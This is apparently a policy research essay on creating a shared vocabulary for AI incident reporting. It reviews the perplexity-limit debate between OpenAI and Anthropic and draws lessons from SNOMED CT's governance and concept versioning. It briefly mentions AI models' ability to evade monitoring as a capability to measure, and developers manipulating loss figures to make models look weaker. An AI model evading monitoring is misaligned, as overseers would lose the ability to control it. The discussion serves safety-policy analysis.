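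OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to about 47% at 0.76.

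OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity on this sample had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A change that large would be easy to miss if each developer described its test results in its own terms.

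Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

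Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. As a yardstick, it also leaves less room for argument than Anthropic's approach, which asks developers to make a strong case that their models are safe. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

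Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but objected to basing a limit on it. The objections were that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or test, and that a limit would encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

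Kaplan's figures support the point about reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, about 0.876, but scored only 137.

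In these comparisons, Kaplan tested OpenAI's measure against Anthropic's private index, which outsiders can't reproduce. But OpenAI's own graph supports the same conclusion. Nobody who had used both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, would call them equally capable, yet Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between them.

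Pachocki had already conceded much of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties from OpenAI's post: comparing developers is hard, perplexity isn't tied to tests that anyone can act on, it doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much to rely on one imperfect measure. Kaplan prefers several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and has offered to share data.

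Nobody can yet use perplexity to compare the two companies' models directly. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Mowshowitz adds that results also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Scoring per character would remove the tokenizer difference.

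Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a common test set. It would have to keep the texts secret, or developers could train on them. An industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum might hold them, though a body independent of the companies would be more credible.

A common test set wouldn't stop a developer from making a model look weaker than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero and so never produces it. The model could be extremely capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once. Subtler cases are harder to judge, because a developer may have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or train a model to predict several tokens at a time. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because they think developers could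 improve a flawed standard once it existed.

Perplexity could at most supplement a shared vocabulary. Doctors in every country can measure temperature the same way, but they still need separate names for malaria and flu. Two models with the same perplexity may differ in how much they could help someone make a weapon, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

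In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) take an approach that might suit a vocabulary better. They want to limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, so they need a definition of that work that companies can't easily evade. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They also want reasonable experts to agree on what the definition covers, even when they disagree about whether a given activity improves models.

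Definitions of dangerous capabilities could aim for the same kind of agreement. Two testers can probably agree that a model guided people with a stated level of training through certain laboratory steps, using certain tools, in a certain number of hours, even if they never agree on whether that amounts to "significant" help with a biological weapon. If the vocabulary recorded the result and the test conditions, each developer could apply its own threshold, and others could check the result against theirs.

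## Who owns the vocabulary: members, votes, fees and exit

Developers and regulators could record test results in common terms only if somebody defined the terms and paid to maintain them. For SNOMED CT, a company controlled by its member countries does this. The company is legally named the International Health Terminology Standards Development Organisation (IHTSDO) and trades as SNOMED International. Its constitution, the *Articles of Association* (now in version 2.5), covers who may join, how members vote, what they pay and what they keep if they leave.

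### How nine countries bought SNOMED CT

The College of American Pathologists owned SNOMED CT until 2007. In 2003 the US National Library of Medicine bought a five-year licence that made SNOMED CT free to use in the US but not abroad.

Nine countries then founded an association to buy the rights: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Lithuania, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. *International Health Data Standards Development Organisation (IHTSDO)*, by the Library's deputy director (Humphreys 2007), dates the association's founding in Denmark to 9 March and its purchase of SNOMED CT, for $7.8 million, to 24 April. The College stayed on under a three-year support contract, so the new owner didn't have to replace the College's expertise at once.

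The founders chose Denmark as the organisation's legal home partly because Danish law suited this kind of non-profit. According to CAP Today's *New “international face” for SNOMED terminology*, they also wanted the legal structure outside the US and the UK, the two countries that had created SNOMED CT. The organisation has since become an English company based in London. Looking neutral presumably mattered less once dozens of countries had joined.

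Eight of the nine founders made set-up payments towards the purchase:

| Founding member | Set-up payment (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5,427,741 |
| Australia | 1,100,000 |
| Canada | 785,401 |
| Netherlands | 398,343 |
| Sweden | 248,527 |
| Denmark | 170,692 |
| New Zealand | 107,776 |
| Lithuania | 10,789 |
| **Total** | **8,249,269** |

The payments totaled some $450,000 more than the purchase price, and the UK paid about two-thirds of that total. Australia paid more than Canada, which has a larger economy, so the payments didn't simply follow national income.

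The US paid nothing towards the purchase, but in effect contributed a steady income through its annual fee. *Transition of SNOMED CT to the New International Organization* (Humphreys and Auld, 2007) sums up the American aims as "Don't get less" and "Don't pay more". The US was in a strong position to insist on both, because its 2003 licence let it keep using the last version it had received for ever. Its annual fee was also going to be the largest, at about $5.5 million, and the founders set the other countries' fees in proportion to it. The National Library of Medicine noted that it would have paid the College the same amount under the old contract.

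Each of the other founders can ask the board to deduct its set-up payment from later fees. When several ask at once, the board must start with the country whose remaining credit is largest relative to its national income. Although the board can refuse, the UK's $5.43 million was at least partly an advance on later fees. It bought no extra influence, since the UK has one vote, the same as Lithuania, which paid $10,789. Governments keen to start an AI vocabulary could pay for it in the same way without controlling it afterwards.

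Membership grew slowly at first. LIMSWiki's *International Health Terminology Standards Development Organisation* counts 29 members in December 2016, almost ten years after the purchase. There were 48 at the end of 2023. SNOMED International's *Members*, which has a map dated September 2026, gives a total of 54.

### Members and votes

Each territory can have only one member. A territory is normally a country with a vote in the United Nations, but the members can make exceptions, which is presumably how Hong Kong joined. The member must be a government agency or another body that the national government endorses, and the government can later transfer its endorsement to another. The US member is still the National Library of Medicine.

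The rule prevents two ministries, or a ministry and a hospital group, from both claiming to speak for a country. It also gives users one place to go, since the member licenses SNOMED CT within its territory, records reported problems and passes on requests for changes. A shared AI vocabulary would need a similar rule, because several authorities in one country may receive incident reports, and each could want its own definitions.

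Members vote in the General Assembly, which meets twice a year and decides the budget and strategy. Every member has one vote, but some decisions need more than a simple majority:

| Decision | Majority required | Votes needed if all 54 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Raise total annual fees by up to 3% | More than half of votes cast | 28 |
| Raise total annual fees by more than 3% | Two-thirds of votes cast | 36 |
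| Cancel a country's membership | Two-thirds of votes cast, after the board recommends it | 36 |
| Charge a special one-off fee | More than two-thirds of members present, and more than half of all members | 37 |
| Change the Articles | Same as for a special fee | 37 |
| Dissolve the organisation | Same as for a special fee, at two assemblies in a row | 37 each time |

Low attendance makes some of these decisions much easier to pass. The Assembly can act when just over half of the representatives are present. If 28 came and all of them voted, 15 could approve a 3% fee rise for all members. Changing the Articles would still require at least 28 members to vote in favor, however few attended.

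If the members dissolve the organisation, SNOMED CT must go to a non-profit body that agrees to keep using it for the same purposes. The members can't sell it and share the proceeds. A similar clause for a shared AI vocabulary would reassure anyone worried that a company might buy it after its founders lost interest.

### The board and the experts

The Assembly elects a Management Board of up to 12 directors, which oversees the organisation and appoints its chief executive. Directors must act in the interests of the organisation, and SNOMED International's *Governance and advisory* states that they "do not represent their countries". Nobody can be both a director and a country's representative in the Assembly. Up to three representatives may attend board meetings and speak, but can't vote.

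Humphreys describes a first board of nine directors in 2007, one for each member country. Twelve seats could not hold a director from each of 54 countries. Directors who no longer speak for a government can also more easily support a decision that is inconvenient for it. This would probably matter more in AI, where a country might be home to the company whose incident prompted a change in a definition.

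SNOMED International's staff take advice on medical questions from specialist groups, and countries don't settle these questions by voting in the Assembly. According to its guide for members, SNOMED International fills the groups in two ways. Countries nominate people to some of them, such as the group for managers of national content. For others, including the editorial group, anyone can be nominated, and SNOMED International chooses on the basis of skill. A separate Member Forum, with two people from each country, advises on which work should come first but has no vote.

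An AI body could copy this division fairly directly. Governments could vote on the budget, while people who have investigated incidents could advise on how to define terms such as loss of control. Politics would still affect the definitions, because in AI the wording can determine whether a company has broken the law.

### Software vendors and other licensed users

A software company, hospital or researcher with a licence to use SNOMED CT is called an affiliate. SNOMED International has issued affiliate licences to more than 50,000 individuals and organisations, none of which has a vote. Software vendors can give advice through a SNOMED International forum, and their staff may be chosen for the skills-based expert groups.

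Vendors have some reason to want more say in SNOMED CT, since they build it into the systems that doctors use and have to do much of the work when it changes. But if every affiliate had a vote, affiliates would outnumber the countries by almost a thousand to one, and the organisation would answer mainly to the businesses it licenses. Vendors can also seek a change indirectly, by asking the member in any country where they operate to support it.

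AI developers are in a stronger position than medical software vendors because they hold most of the evidence about what their models did. If the vocabulary's owner gave them no vote, it would still need their cooperation, so its advisory groups would need real influence over its decisions.

### How a member can challenge bad work

A member that finds a serious fault in SNOMED CT can file a change request, but the Articles also let it send the organisation a formal defect notice. A country might do this if a new release put heart attack under the wrong parent, so that searches for heart disease missed thousands of patients. The organisation would then have 60 days to reply, with reasons, that it had fixed the fault or was fixing it, that it saw no serious fault, or that a repair wasn't practical or appropriate.

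If the organisation didn't reply, or the country disagreed with the answer, the country could demand specific steps, including changes of policy or staff. The organisation would then have to call a special meeting of the General Assembly to vote on the demand. If the organisation still failed to do what these rules required, the country could resign "for cause" and keep a member's rights to SNOMED CT, including new releases, for up to a year.

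The procedure guarantees a complaining country an answer and a hearing, but not that the fault will be fixed. The country has only one vote at the special meeting, so it has to persuade the others that the fault matters to them too. That seems reasonable for a shared product, because other countries may consider the proposed correction a mistake.

A regulator that relied on a shared AI term to enforce the law would want a similar right, probably with a shorter deadline. If the term's owner had 60 days to reply, companies facing the AI Act's 15-day reporting deadline might have to file reports using a faulty term before they got an answer.

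### What each country pays

SNOMED International divides its costs according to the size of each member's economy:

member's fee = total fee × (member's national income ÷ all members' national income)

The fee formula uses the World Bank's figures for gross national income. SNOMED International's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) gives the organisation's income for that year as $13.2 million. Some of this came from licences in non-member countries, but it is a reasonable estimate of the total fee. A country with 1% of the members' combined national income would pay $132,000, and one with 5% would pay $660,000.

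SNOMED International's *2025 Membership Joining Fee* lists fees for countries that haven't joined. A new member pays a joining fee equal to one full annual fee, on top of its first annual fee, so the list also shows roughly what membership would cost each year. The joining fee was $2,538,817 for China, $975,491 for Japan, $407,788 for Italy, $321,967 for Brazil and $16 for Tuvalu, a Pacific island state. China would have paid about $5.1 million in its first year if it had joined by the end of March.

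A large new member can lower fees for the existing members. If China joined and total fees stayed at $13.2 million, the existing members' fees would fall by about 16% from the following year. The members could instead keep their fees the same and spend the extra money.

Increases above 3% need a two-thirds majority, but the organisation adds new members' full annual fees to the current total before applying the 3%. With China, the total would rise from $13.2 million to about $15.7 million, and a simple majority could then approve up to $16.2 million. That is almost a quarter more than before, although existing members' rate would have risen by only 3%.

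The rule limits total fees but not any single country's fee, so a country whose economy grows faster than the others' will pay more even if the total doesn't change. If the Assembly rejects a proposed increase, fees continue at the existing level. Members unhappy with the budget therefore can't cut off funding by voting no, but they can still leave the organisation short of money. In 2023 it had a deficit of about $470,000, after a surplus of $1.9 million the year before.

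Large countries could object that they pay far more for the same vote. China would provide roughly 16% of the fees but have one vote in 55, and Tuvalu could have the same vote for $16. The special majorities don't help, because they are based on the number of countries, not the fees they pay. But if votes had been weighted by fees in 2007, the US and the UK would have dominated an organisation that its founders wanted to look international. In practice, a large country's best protection is probably that the others would have to replace its fee if it left.

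An AI vocabulary should cost much less to run than SNOMED CT, because it might begin with a few hundred concepts, whereas SNOMED International maintains hundreds of thousands. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to keep governments from joining.

### Leaving

A member can resign with 180 days' notice, but it gets no refund and no share of the organisation's assets. Soon after giving notice, it must warn its licensed users that it won't be able to supply them with future versions.

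After leaving, the country may keep using and distributing the last version released before its membership ended. It may also keep using its existing national extension, but it can't create a new one and appears to lose the right to modify the one it has. Its hospitals' records therefore remain readable, but its vocabulary stops developing. A country that had left at the end of 2019 would have had no right as a former member to use the versions that included COVID-19 or to add the disease in its own extension.

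This makes splitting off expensive, though nobody can stop a country from doing it. The country would have to build a replacement vocabulary that covered new diseases, treatments and tests, and either convert its records or use two systems side by side. It couldn't edit its old copy, because only SNOMED International may change the core. Its software suppliers would have to support an old version for one country while their other customers moved on. A hospital that wanted updates could get its own licence from SNOMED International, but might have to pay for something it used to receive free.

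The right to keep the last version also makes joining safer. Without it, SNOMED International could demand any fee from a country by threatening to make decades of that country's patient records unusable. The US had obtained the same protection from the College in 2003, and the founders gave it to every member.

The Articles also make this right hard to take away. A change that would leave departing members worse off takes effect only 180 days after the vote, and it doesn't apply to countries that have already left. The notice period is also 180 days, and it starts only when the board confirms receipt of the resignation, so a country that waited for the result of the vote could miss the deadline by a few days. But members receive the agenda three weeks before a meeting, so a worried country could resign in time.

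Some countries do leave. The 2023 report calls Poland, which joined that year, a returning member. Neither Poland nor Kazakhstan, also a member in 2023, appears in SNOMED International's more recent list of representatives, *General Assembly*. The list marks vacant seats as "TBA", so both countries may have left. Poland's return fits the idea that staying outside has disadvantages, though its reasons may have had nothing to do with the exit rules.

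SNOMED International can impose these conditions only because it owns the rights to SNOMED CT. Much of the material for an AI vocabulary is open, such as the reporting tool in *FLARE-AI*. If the vocabulary were equally open, a country or company could leave with all of it and the right to change it. The owner could discourage this by keeping control of the name and the part of an identifier that shows who created a term, as SNOMED International does. Anyone could then use the vocabulary for free, but not present an altered copy as the original.

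### Countries and users outside

China has the largest economy of any country outside SNOMED International. Hong Kong has a seat in the General Assembly, but mainland China doesn't. *Challenges and Solutions in Deploying Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine—Clinical Terms* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in April that China was not a formal member. It also reports that more than 20 Chinese hospitals use SNOMED CT under affiliate licences.

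Wu and colleagues object to the cost of licences, restrictions on use and the lack of a voice. Many Chinese institutions got their licences through companies and are not authorised to translate SNOMED CT or request new concepts directly from SNOMED International. One co-author, Mengchun Gong, has the same name as a member of SNOMED International's board in 2023, so the criticism may not come entirely from outsiders.

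Wu and colleagues' complaint about having no voice is convincing. When they compared SNOMED CT with two sets of terms used in China, 30% of the terms in one and 43% in the other were either too vague to match or missing from SNOMED CT. Membership would give China an official route for proposing the missing terms, but it wouldn't help with the vague ones. It would let China add a national extension but not otherwise modify SNOMED CT, contrary to what the commentary suggests. It also wouldn't solve other problems they describe, such as old hospital software and a shortage of training.

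Whether national membership saves money depends on how many hospitals want to use SNOMED CT. In non-member countries, SNOMED International charges a hospital up to $1,954 a year, or $1,303 at the next rate down. Twenty Chinese hospitals would pay at most about $39,000 a year, compared with over $2.5 million for national membership. Membership would become cheaper at between 1,300 and 1,950 hospitals, depending on the rate, and China has many more than that. The membership fee looks reasonable for a government that has already decided on national use, but high for one still testing whether SNOMED CT suits the country.

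Humphreys and Auld write that SNOMED International's founders set the fees for users in non-member countries "to make country membership desirable". Membership has grown sixfold since then, but nobody can tell how much the fees contributed. The 2025 price list shows that Japan, Italy and Brazil still hadn't joined.

Hospitals in low-income countries pay nothing. In 2007 the organisation also offered countries below a certain income permanent rights for a single payment of eight times the annual fee. A foundation or anyone else could pay this for them.

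Anyone who uses SNOMED CT in more than one country needs a separate licence for each member country where they use it, according to SNOMED International's *What license do I need in order to use SNOMED CT*. For non-member countries, they need a licence from SNOMED International itself, which they must renew every year. Large software companies can presumably handle this paperwork, but it could deter a small one.

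Charging outsiders would do more damage in AI than in medicine. A country that doesn't use SNOMED CT mainly hurts its own patients and researchers, whereas if China stayed outside an AI vocabulary, everyone would lose comparable reports from some of the world's leading developers. An AI body could still reserve votes for paying members, but it would do better to let anyone use the terms for free and to accept requests for new terms from countries that hadn't joined.

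## Defining, releasing and retiring concepts

SNOMED International gave COVID-19 a code in January 2020, before the disease had its present name. The National Library of Medicine (2020) listed concept 840539006 as "Disease caused by 2019 novel coronavirus (disorder)". In March, SNOMED International changed the name and kept the number. It had filed the new virus under a much older concept for the SARS coronavirus. Editors later found that this older concept had two meanings and proposed to retire it. The histories of these two concepts include most of the changes a term in a shared vocabulary can go through.

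### How software builds the hierarchy

Editors define a concept by giving it one or more parents and, usually, some attributes. Hao, Abeysinghe and colleagues (2023), in *Logical definition-based identification of potential missing concepts in SNOMED CT*, set out the definition of "malignant epithelial neoplasm of thyroid", a thyroid cancer that begins in the cells lining the gland:

- Is a: malignant tumor of thyroid gland
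- Is a: malignant epithelial neoplasm
- Associated morphology: malignant epithelial neoplasm, *with* finding site: thyroid structure

The last line puts two attributes in one group. Editors need groups to match each kind of damage to its site when a concept has several of both. Without a separate group for each injury, a search for burned wrists would wrongly return a concept for a broken wrist with a burned foot.

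*Enriching a primary health care version of ICD-10 using SNOMED CT mapping* describes a concept as fully defined if its relationships distinguish it from all other concepts, and as primitive if they don't. Dull chest pain is easy to define fully, since any dull pain in the chest qualifies. Migraine would be harder, because many other headaches share its site and no short list of attributes separates it from all of them.

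The distinction affects the classifier, the program that works out the hierarchy from the editors' definitions. If an editor added a concept for dull chest pain that starts suddenly, the classifier could file it under dull chest pain automatically. If migraine were primitive, an editor adding a new kind of migraine would have to name migraine as its parent, because a primitive definition never gives enough conditions to prove that something belongs under it.

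Classifiers depend on editors defining similar things in the same way. *Analysing Syntactic Regularities and Irregularities in SNOMED-CT* describes how a classifier correctly placed "Dizziness present" and "Paralysis present" under "Clinical finding present", but not "On examination - joint effusion present", because of how editors had defined it. A researcher searching for all findings that were present would have missed joint effusion.

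Editors also sometimes give a concept the wrong status. When Lee and colleagues checked 58 CT scan concepts in Canada's edition, they flagged 28 for breaking editorial rules. In several cases, the attributes fully described the concept but editors had left it marked as primitive. The classifier would then be unable to place narrower scans under it.

SNOMED CT uses a deliberately simple logic so that software can classify hundreds of thousands of concepts efficiently, but this logic doesn't let editors define a concept by what is absent. An AI vocabulary built on the same logic couldn't define a near miss as an incident without harm. It would need "no harm" as a value that people record, which is probably better because a blank field may only mean that nobody checked for harm.

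### Numbers that outlast names

SNOMED CT identifiers have no clinical meaning, but they have parts, which SNOMED International describes in *SCTID Representation*. In 22298006, the identifier for a heart attack, 22298 is an item number. SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers* explains that the next two digits, 00, show that the number belongs to a concept in the core and not to a description or a relationship. The final 6 is a check digit, which software can calculate from the other digits. If a nurse swapped two digits and typed 22289006, the check would fail and the software could reject the number before it reached the patient's record.

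Item numbers usually follow the arbitrary order in which editors add content, according to SNOMED International's *Item-Identifier Digits*, so neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common. Concepts from other organisations have longer numbers that include a namespace identifier. In 461911000124106, an American code for a throat swab, the identifier 1000124 shows that the concept comes from the US extension. Each organisation may issue numbers only within its own namespace, so two countries can create concepts at the same time without using the same number.

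SNOMED CT identifies each concept by a meaningless number, so its editors can move a concept anywhere in the hierarchy without affecting the records that contain it. In ICD, the I in I50.0 places heart failure in the chapter on diseases of the circulation, so moving it to another chapter would require a new code.

Editors can also change a concept's name. On 9 March 2020, SNOMED International published a special release with new names for COVID-19 and six related concepts, including the virus, the vaccination and suspected cases. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT March 2020 International Edition* (2020), editors added 24 descriptions and retired 15, but changed no concepts or relationships. SNOMED International therefore didn't recall the January release, and it encouraged but did not require users to update. The code for COVID-19 was still 840539006, so hospital records that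 had used it in February remained correct.

Canada Health Infoway, which maintains the Canadian edition, said the old concepts could stay because the new names counted as technical corrections. Everyone knew that the first names were temporary, and the meaning hadn't changed. If a concept's meaning had changed, the editors would have had to retire it and create another with a new number.

### Rows that nobody overwrites

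SNOMED International publishes each concept as a dated row in a file. To change the concept, it adds another row with the same identifier and a later date, and leaves the old row as it was. SNOMED International's *History Mechanism* follows an example concept, 101291009, from creation to retirement:

| Date | Active? | Module | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2007 | Yes | 1 | Primitive |
| 1 January 2008 | Yes | 2 | Primitive |
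| 1 July 2008 | Yes | 2 | Fully defined |
| 1 January 2009 | No | 2 | Primitive |

A module is a package of content with one organisation responsible for it. The latest row before September 2008 shows that the concept was active and fully defined at that time. The return to "primitive" in the last row is not significant, because a retired concept also loses its relationships.

SNOMED International's *Release Types* defines the forms each release comes in. The full files contain every version of everything since 2002, the snapshot files contain only the latest version, and the delta files contain only what has changed since the previous release. A hospital can use the snapshot, but a researcher with ten-year-old records would need the full files.

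The history has gaps. If editors change a concept five times between releases, the files show only the final result. Lee and colleagues note that editors also give no reason when they retire a relationship. In AI, where wording can have legal consequences, the vocabulary's owner would do well to publish its reasons and rejected drafts too.

In 2022, SNOMED International switched from publishing the International Edition twice a year to publishing it monthly. Its *Frequent releases of SNOMED CT International Edition support greater interoperability* (2022) dates the change to January. The National Library of Medicine's *February 2022 SNOMED CT International Edition Available for Download* (2022) calls the February release the first monthly one, presumably because a January release was due anyway. Countries may still update only twice a year.

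Monthly releases let editors correct mistakes sooner and reduce countries' need for their own temporary codes. They also leave less time for checking. According to SNOMED International's *TOPIC 1*, the planners assumed that they would do less quality assurance but automate more of it, and that any errors they missed would be fixed in the next release.

SNOMED International has more than 200 scripts for checking content automatically. Such scripts can find a missing field or a link to something that doesn't exist, but they can't detect a medically wrong definition. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Extension Guide* therefore tells countries to have people review new content after the first automated checks and before the last ones.

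SNOMED International sometimes takes a concept from a country's extension into the core. If SNOMED International and the extension's publisher both released the concept on the last day of the same month, users got duplicates. SNOMED International's *Proposal to change the International Monthly release dates* explains that no script could catch this because the two releases were completely separate. SNOMED International began checking such transfers by hand. From September 2023 it also moved its release day to the first of the month, which it announced in *The SNOMED CT International Edition to be published on first day* (2023).

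### Why editors retire concepts

When a concept becomes unusable, editors mark it as inactive rather than deleting it. They usually give a reason, and they link the concept to a replacement if there is one. The table combines the December 2025 counts from Lee and colleagues with the links that editors must now supply under SNOMED International's *Changes to Components*.

| Reason for retirement | Concepts | Link to a replacement |
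|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 38,888 | "Same as" one concept |
| Ambiguous | 32,800 | "Possibly equivalent to" one or more |
| Breaks editorial policy | 15,807 | "Replaced by" one, "alternative" to any number, or none |
| Outdated | 9,041 | "Replaced by" one, "possibly replaced by" several, or none |
| Derived from a classification | 9,011 | Usually "replaced by" the parent, or "partially equivalent to" several |
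| Erroneous | 2,545 | "Replaced by" one |
| Meaning unknown | 415 | None |

Editors had also marked 22,433 concepts as moved elsewhere and 12,869 as "limited", a reason they stopped using for new retirements in 2018. In total, they had retired 143,809 concepts. If the 378,000 concepts in the December 2025 release include only those still in use, editors have retired more than a quarter of all the concepts they have published.

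Half of the retired concepts were duplicates or ambiguous. Both faults make statistics less accurate, because doctors may record one disease under two numbers or two diseases under one. Many of the duplicates probably date from the merger that created SNOMED CT, since the two older terminologies covered much of the same medicine. Only about 6% of the retired concepts were outdated, so editors have retired far more concepts because of faults in the vocabulary than because medicine changed.

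The counts are a poor guide to how many errors remain. They have built up over more than two decades, and a vocabulary whose editors never looked for duplicates would have a duplicate count of zero. They also leave out errors that editors fix without retiring a concept. For example, SNOMED CT has no retirement reason for inconsistency, because editors mostly fix it by revising concepts that stay in use.

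The table is better evidence of honest record-keeping, because SNOMED International uses it to tell users that 32,800 of its old codes could have meant more than one thing and that it couldn't work out what another 415 meant. A hospital with those codes in its records can treat them with caution. If the owner of an AI vocabulary quietly corrected ambiguous terms, old reports would appear more precise than they were. The owner might be especially tempted to do this if a regulator had relied on those terms.

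The type of link shows how closely the new concept matches the old one, as SNOMED International's *Draft Editorial Guidance* notes. Software can safely follow a "same as" link, but a person needs to look at the record when the link is "possibly equivalent to". Following a link takes one short query. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* gives an example that starts from the retired concept 224799004 (unfamiliar environment) and returns its replacement, 1186687002.

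Researchers need these links because retired codes stay in patients' records. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* describes an NHS table that grades the links from 0 to 3. A grade of 0 means the old concept always falls under the new one, while a grade of 3 means the old concept had at least two distinct meanings. A researcher can confidently count the cases graded 0 and report separately how much adding the doubtful ones changes the total.

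### The SARS coronavirus

The older virus concept, 415360003, had this kind of double meaning. In 2022 the National Library of Medicine asked where the COVID-19 virus belonged in the hierarchy, and editors reviewed its parent concept. SNOMED International's *IHTSDO-1233 Fast Track* (2022) explains that the fully specified name referred to a species of virus, but the everyday name, "SARS coronavirus", referred to the strain that caused the 2002–2004 outbreak. The COVID-19 virus belongs to that species but is a different strain.

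The draft compared three solutions. Editors could keep the existing concept for the species and create a new one for the strain, but most users had probably meant the strain, so their records would have the wrong code. Editors could also keep the existing concept for the strain and rename it. That would affect few users, but it would change the concept's official meaning, which the rules forbid.

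The editors preferred to retire the concept as ambiguous and create two new ones. This makes more work for users, who have to choose between the replacements, but no old record acquires a meaning its author didn't intend. The editors also had to consider 140 subtypes of the strain and six other concepts whose definitions used the virus, including the disease SARS. They proposed to retire the subtypes as outdated. They wanted to make all these changes in one monthly release, so that nobody would receive a half-finished version.

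### What audits found in the core

Outside researchers have found many errors in concepts that are still in use. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* (Halper, Perl and colleagues, 2017) summarises audits of unusually complicated concepts. One audit covered the hierarchy for specimens, such as blood and tissue samples, in the 2009 release. About a fifth of the hierarchy's concepts were "overlapping", meaning they inherited from two or more families of similar concepts. Of these, 55% had errors, compared with 29% of the others. SNOMED CT's chief terminologist confirmed the errors, which included wrong parents and wrong attributes.

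Those rates apply to one hierarchy in an old release, and other parts of SNOMED CT did better. Among concepts for bleeding, 39% of the overlapping ones had errors, compared with 9% of the rest. The error rate also rose with the number of families a concept belonged to, from about 27% for two families to 64% for four or more.

Correcting errors didn't make the specimen hierarchy more accurate overall. Halper and colleagues found as many faulty ones among its overlapping concepts in 2009 as they had in the 2004 release, but the errors were different. Editors had introduced some of the new errors while fixing old ones and others while adding concepts. An AI vocabulary would therefore need a fresh audit after each large revision.

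Concepts with similar names can have definitions that don't match. Agrawal (2018), in *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*, looked for such mismatches among medical procedures. According to Lee and colleagues, the problems the study reported included inconsistent, incorrect and missing relationships. A reader would expect procedures with similar names to appear in the same searches, but they may not, because the classifier uses only the definitions.

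Hao and colleagues had software propose concepts that seemed to be missing from the March 2021 US edition of SNOMED CT, each with a name and a definition, and then looked for them in the September 2022 edition. By then, editors had added or renamed concepts to match 91 of the proposed names, but in 62 of those cases their definition differed from the software's. This shows that agreeing on a name leaves much of the definition open. It doesn't give an error rate for SNOMED CT, because the software's definition may have been the worse one.

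Some of the inconsistency probably comes from editors working without enough templates. In *Structural Patterns under X-Rays*, López-García and Schulz (2016) examined the patterns of attributes in definitions and found that over 30% of the patterns occurred only once. A sample of 50 of those contained redundancy, omissions and inconsistency. An AI vocabulary with a few hundred concepts could avoid much of this by giving editors one template for each kind of event, and people could check every definition by hand.

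### A concept for the theft of model weights

The following concept is invented, as are its numbers and dates. Suppose that the owner of an AI vocabulary publishes it on 1 January 2028:

- Identifier: 417005
- Fully specified name: Theft of model weights (event)
- Synonyms: weight theft, stolen weights
- Is a: security breach of an AI system
- Affected asset: model weights
- Action: taking without permission
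- Status: fully defined

The identifier follows SNOMED CT's pattern, with 417 as the item number, 00 for a concept and 5 as the check digit, though it would belong to a separate system. The definition includes only what is true of every theft, so it leaves out harm, which the laws treat differently, and who took the weights and how. People could record each of these in a separate field.

If editors later wanted a concept for theft by an employee, they could define it with the same asset and action as 417005 and add the type of thief. The classifier would then automatically place it under 417005, because 417005 is fully defined. "Loss of control" would have to start as a primitive concept, since lawyers still disagree about when it applies.

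During 2028, developers file 40 reports with the code 417005. An editor notices that they have used it in two ways. Some use it only when somebody copied the weights, while others also use it for break-ins where an intruder could reach the weights but may not have copied them. The same confusion could easily arise in practice, because California's SB 53 separates access to the weights from their removal and the EU's code of practice doesn't.

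The editor now has much the same choice as SNOMED International had with the SARS coronavirus. Restricting 417005 to copying would turn some of the old reports into claims that their authors never made. Widening it to all access would make copying impossible to count. The editor therefore retires it as ambiguous on 1 January 2029 and creates two concepts:

| Identifier | Date | Active? | Name | Link |
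|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417005 | 1 January 2028 | Yes | Theft of model weights | |
| 417005 | 1 January 2029 | No | Theft of model weights | Possibly equivalent to 1039008 or 1040005 |
| 1039008 | 1 January 2029 | Yes | Unauthorised access to model weights | |
| 1040005 | 1 January 2029 | Yes | Unauthorised copying of model weights | |

The editor defines copying as a kind of access, so a search for unauthorised access (1039008) also finds every report of copying (1040005). "Unauthorised access" has to include going beyond one's permission, or it would exclude an engineer who was allowed to run the model but took a copy home. There is no separate concept for access without copying, partly because the logic can't express an absence and partly because a developer often can't be sure that nobody made a copy.

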